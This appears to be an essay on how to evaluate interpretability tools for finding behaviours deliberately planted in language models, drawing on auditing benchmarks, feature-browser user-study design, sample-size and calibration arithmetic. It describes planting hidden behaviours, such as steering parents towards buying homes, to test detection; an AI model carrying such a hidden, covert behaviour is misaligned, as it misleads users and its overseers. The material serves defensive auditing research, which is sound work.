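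Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. In eight comparisons, the activation oracle was less successful with the mixed-in data in two, more successful in two and about equally successful in four. SAEs provided so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

Zhong and colleagues have a good reply to the objection. If a tool fails on a planted behaviour that is easier to find than a natural one, we should expect it to fail on the natural one too. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. On this view, Pando's results for SAEs and circuit tracing still count against both methods.

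### Or too strange?

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which casts doubt on that reply's assumption that planting makes every tool's job easier. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 80 of Pando's models with the original Gemma. The Pando models' chat quality was 85.7% of Gemma's, but their written reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from Gemma's.

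The researchers then planted the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This damaged the models less. The logit lens's ability to recover the rules improved most in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most. So a tool can fail on a model with planted rules partly because the model is damaged, and it might do better on an undamaged one. The evidence is a correlation, and changing the training method could have affected the tool in other ways.

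Zhong and colleagues deliberately trained some of Pando's models to give no explanations, so that nobody could learn the rule by asking. Wang and colleagues, however, consider a model that can only answer "yes" or "no" a poor stand-in for the models people use. Models that give no explanations are useful for isolating what a tool contributes, but they can't show how much it would add for someone who can also talk to the model.

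In AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training examples mistakenly taught the model to write a user's message instead of its own reply. After this training, some models finished an answer and then invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from KTO models. An agent that correctly reported this behaviour would have been wrong according to the answer key.

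The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the paper's experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The averages in the blog post may predate this correction. Three of the retrained models still had side effects, such as wandering off topic or making up facts about PRISM-4.

One way to limit the damage is to undo part of the training. Wang and colleagues average the weights of the original and planted models:

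W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted

With q = 0.7, the model keeps 70% of each change that training made to its weights. A lower q restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers need a value that preserves enough of both. Merging may preserve more of the original model's abilities, but the behaviour was still trained in deliberately. A bias that a model picks up gradually from millions of ordinary documents could be spread through the network quite differently.

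## How should a new exploration tool be evaluated?

Toolmakers can check whether people reach true conclusions with a tool by planting behaviours in a model for them to find, but few do. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for seeing how inputs interact in a model's predictions. Five machine learning experts tried it in a study of whether it was understandable, usable and helpful. In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), two experts thought aloud while they explored a model, then filled in two questionnaires. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports from interviews that the main circuit graph often overwhelmed people. Small studies like these are good at finding crowded graphs and confusing buttons, but they aren't designed to measure how often a tool leads people to believe something false.

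### The case for claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition. They consider intuition essential for deciding what to ask, but warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it shows the network accurately.

When researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, often produced similar maps. People may therefore find a saliency map convincing because it traces the outline of, say, a cat in the image.

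Their other example is the unit that responds mainly to one class of image. Researchers had often assumed that such units were important to a network's performance. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on this kind of selectivity and found that reducing it usually did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it. This is stronger evidence than the results of silencing a unit in a trained network, which show only how well the network performs without a unit it had during training.

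They ask researchers to test three assumptions that a picture of a unit encourages: that the picture is representative of what the unit does, that the unit has a distinct job, and that the unit is typical of the network. Researchers should also show examples beside a suitable baseline, say where those examples fall in the full range, and measure the effect they describe. If a method is meant to inform people, researchers should test it in controlled experiments with people.

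Leavitt and Morcos show what a strong hypothesis looks like by rewriting a vague claim about neurons in four steps. The same steps work for a claim about a feature browser.

| Strength | Claim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The browser gives researchers insight into a model | No result would count against it |
| Weak | Researchers will find features related to a hidden behaviour | A large dictionary contains related features by chance |
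| Average | Researchers with the browser will identify more hidden behaviours than researchers without it | Success wouldn't show why the browser helped |
| Strong | They will identify about 50% instead of 37%, and the gain will vanish if the browser recommends random features. If the browser helps only by giving people more to ask about, random features will help just as much | The claim covers only the behaviours in the test |

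*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates two kinds of claims about interpretability. Researchers can check claims about mathematical properties without users, while a user study can disprove the claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs.

### A study of one feature browser

Suppose a team has built a browser for a chatbot's SAE features and wants to test the strong claim. The team needs models with known answers, so it trains 24 copies of the chatbot. It plants a different behaviour in each of 18 copies, using several training methods, and gives the other six the same amount of training on ordinary conversations. One of the 18 steers users towards buying a home instead of renting, but only if they mention having children. The team must not have used any of these models to develop the browser.

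The participants should be people who would use the browser, such as interpretability researchers who did not help build it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that expertise can distort results, because an explanation that is clear to these researchers may be unclear to others. The team should therefore group participants by experience and randomly assign them to conditions within each group.

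Everyone gets two hours of training, including practice on a planted model whose answer they learn afterwards. People without the browser spend the time practising questioning a model, so that the study doesn't compare trained people with untrained ones. The wording of the questions also matters. Lincroft and colleagues reviewed their quiz after the study and found that one item depended on vocabulary from only one of the two tools.

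Each participant then has 90 minutes with each of four models, three with planted behaviours and one without, in random order. Participants know that some models have nothing planted, but not how many. Everyone has the same time limit because reading feature pages leaves less time for talking to the model. Every half hour, participants record their best hypothesis, which shows whether they abandon wrong hunches.

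Before testing a hypothesis, participants write down a prediction about new inputs. For the housing model, a participant might write, "If parents in ten new cities ask whether to rent or buy, the model will recommend buying at least eight times." They make separate predictions about features, such as which of ten new sentences will activate the "mortgages" feature and whether silencing it will change the advice. The team can score claims about activation, effect and behaviour separately, because a participant may identify the behaviour but be wrong about the feature behind it.

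In a final task, participants could try to fix an error, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends measuring how much an explanation raises people's chances of doing so.

Participants submit at most three hypotheses, instead of AuditBench's ten guesses, and estimate the probability that each is true. They can also report that they found nothing. Judges who don't know which tool a participant used sort the hypotheses into three groups: the planted behaviour, real behaviours that nobody planted, and false findings. The second group is needed because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, the original model has quirks of its own. To tell these quirks from false findings, the team tests the participant's written prediction on new prompts. The team reports the number of false findings per investigation alongside the success rate.

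### What to compare the browser with

| Group | What participants can use |
|---|---|
| Full browser | Chat, recommended features, labels, top-activating examples, a test box and steering |
| Chat only | Chat |
| Examples only | Chat and a plain list of each feature's top-activating examples |
| Scrambled browser | Everything in the full browser, but it recommends features at random |

The chat-only group shows how much people can learn without access to the model's internals. In AuditBench, chat alone was sometimes enough. The examples-only group tests whether the labels, test box and steering are worth building. A simple display can work better than an elaborate one, as photographs did in the image experiments.

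The evaluation includes the scrambled browser because a display can help people without telling them anything about the model. It may make them work more carefully or give them new topics to ask about. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system. Heatmaps of the words that mattered to the system raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random heatmaps, researchers could easily have credited the whole 10-point gain to the explanation.

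The scrambling should be hard for participants to notice. If the coffee label sat above passages about contracts, they would notice within minutes. The team can instead leave every page intact and replace only the features the browser recommends for a conversation with random ones that are active about as often as the originals. Someone who pastes the conversation into a page's test box may still discover the change, so the team should ask everyone at the end whether the browser seemed to work.

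Evaluators can use the models with nothing planted to measure how often people in each of the four groups report a hidden behaviour that isn't there. Suppose the full browser raised the success rate from 37% to 50% but also raised this false alarm rate from 10% to 40%. For a company whose models are mostly harmless, the extra false alarms would outweigh the extra detections.

Before recruiting anyone, the team should check that the display contains the answer. Guo and colleagues check this by estimating how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same information. They tried it on an audit that asked whether a small model had seen toxic comments in training. Three SAE features were enough for nearly the best possible performance, but showing three features improved the actual decisions by only 2 percentage points, and showing five improved them by 4. A language model made those decisions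 in place of people, so the figures can't stand in for human results. But comparing ideal and actual performance helps distinguish a display that lacks the answer from one whose users fail to find it, and those problems need different remedies.

### How many investigations?

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 37% and 50%, this gives

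n = 7.84 × (0.2331 + 0.25) / 0.13² ≈ 225

That is 225 independent investigations per group. Several investigations by one person aren't independent, because a skilled person tends to succeed repeatedly. If each person does m investigations and the correlation between their results is r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With three planted models per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.2, so each group needs 270 investigations, or 90 people. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so each group needs 360 investigations, or 120 people.

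At 90 people per group, the study needs 360 participants for eight hours each. Each group would investigate each of the 24 models 15 times. Each group's 90 investigations of ordinary models would also be enough to detect a rise in false alarms from 20% to 40%, which takes about 79.

These figures assume one main comparison, named in advance, such as full browser against chat only. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among three comparisons would raise the basic requirement from 225 to about 300. Small differences take far more investigations to detect. If the examples-only group succeeded 45% of the time and the full browser group 50%, each group would need about 1,560 investigations.

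Adding participants can't make up for testing too few behaviours. Every group gets the same models, so differences in difficulty balance out, but the browser may help with some behaviours and not others. Testing eighteen behaviours therefore gives only a rough idea of how much the browser would help with a new one.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose participants submit 20 hypotheses and assign a probability of 90% to ten of them and 60% to the other ten. The last column gives the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

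| Stated probability | Hypotheses | True | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 0.26 |
| All | 20 | 11 | 0.295 |

The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. For the first row, it is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33. The participants' overall score was 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Their average confidence was 75%, but only 55% of their hypotheses were true, so they were overconfident by 20 percentage points.

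A Brier score also rewards people for reporting what they actually believe. Someone who believes a hypothesis is 70% likely expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report 90%. Guo and colleagues recommend such rules, called proper scoring rules, for studying people's beliefs. The team could base part of each participant's pay on their score.

Good calibration alone isn't enough. If 11 of the 20 hypotheses were true, someone who gave each one a probability of 55% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help anyone choose which to pursue. The team should therefore report accuracy, average confidence and the Brier score for each group. If the browser raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and confidence by 20, it would have made people more accurate but also more overconfident.

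### What a smaller study can show

Few teams could recruit 360 interpretability researchers. With 20 people per group and one investigation each, a study has 80% power only if the browser raises the success rate from 37% to about 77%. A smaller gain would probably look inconclusive. If 10 of 20 people succeeded with the browser and 7 of 20 without it, the difference would be 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to 45, which is compatible with a large benefit or with harm. Such a result is still worth publishing, because other teams can combine it with their own.

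Small studies can answer some questions well. If an interface problem affects three in ten users, a study of five users has an 83% chance of revealing it. If none of 20 people finds a behaviour, the true success rate is probably below 14%. Even 20 people can give a useful estimate of how well they understand the features, because each person can predict a feature's response to dozens of new sentences in an hour, whereas an investigation gives only one success or failure.

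Each person could also work both with and without the browser, in random order, so that differences in skill between people affect the comparison much less. But someone who gets an idea from the browser can still use it on the next model, when working without the browser. Before the study, AI agents can run hundreds of trial investigations to identify models that are too easy or too hard.

### Judging a tool by its ideas

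Some researchers would object that a study like this measures the wrong thing. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on summary numbers. An experiment can decide between two known hypotheses, but in a new field researchers often don't know which hypotheses to consider. In their own group, summary statistics made a change to SAE-style training look promising until people inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading. A success rate on 18 planted behaviours could be misleading in the same way if finding planted behaviours has little to do with making discoveries.

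Olah and Jermyn propose trusting observations that have too much structure to have come from chance or the instrument. For example, Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope would be convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things first. This is a good argument for believing that something is there, but it helps less in determining what a feature means, because the structure on a feature page can come from the dataset, as it did for random directions in BERT. Olah and Jermyn make a similar point about saliency maps, whose structure comes mostly from the original photograph, and they warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work.

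A related proposal comes from research on data visualization. Shneiderman and Plaisant's *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (2006) proposed following three to five experts for weeks or months as they use a tool in their own work. The researchers decide beforehand what would count as professional success, such as submitting a scientific paper, and give each expert a log book for insights and frustrations. A later guide from their laboratory, HCIL's *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, also judges a tool by analysts' success in their own work.

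In one of Shneiderman and Plaisant's examples, five scientists used a data analysis tool for an hour a week, for up to six weeks. Two dropped out, and the other three made important discoveries, including a link between a gene and body composition. This is impressive for so little time, but the researchers also gave the scientists extra help and improved the software on request, and there was no comparison group. Shneiderman and Plaisant acknowledge that it is often hard to trace a success to a particular tool.

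### A log that keeps the failures

Evaluators could use a complete log of users' hunches to test whether a tool helps people make discoveries. *An Insight-based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, by Saraiya, North and Duca, describes a useful way to code the entries. The researchers watched 30 people with biology training each use one of five tools to explore gene activity data. For every insight, they recorded how long it took, whether it led to a new hypothesis and whether the person had been looking for it. Experts judged whether each insight was correct and rated its value from 1 to 5.

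To evaluate a feature browser, researchers would log each hunch as soon as it occurs to them, before testing it. They would record the display that prompted the hunch, the exact claim, how likely they think it is to be true, and a result that would count against it. Later they would add the outcome and the hours spent. Experts who don't know which tool prompted the hunch would rate its value.

The log must also account for hunches that nobody pursues. Suppose ten researchers record 400 hunches in six months, test 60 and confirm 30. Their success rate looks like 50%. If someone else then tests a random 40 of the other 340 and finds that four are true, that suggests about 34 true hunches among the 340, for a total of 64 out of 400, or 16%. The sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 10% to 28%, but that is still far below 50%.

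To test whether the browser itself makes the difference, researchers could have access to it only in randomly chosen months. Each hunch would count towards the month in which they logged it, even if they confirmed it later. If the browser is good for discovery, the months with access should produce more confirmed hunches rated 4 or 5 in value for each hour worked, including hours lost to false leads. A lower share of correct hunches would then be acceptable. If those months produce more hunches but no increase in confirmed hunches rated 4 or 5, the case that the browser helps discovery would be weaker.

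Even this test could miss a tool's main benefit. Shneiderman and Plaisant point out that major discoveries are very rare, so ten researchers might make none in six months with an excellent browser. A longer log with more researchers would be more likely to record one.
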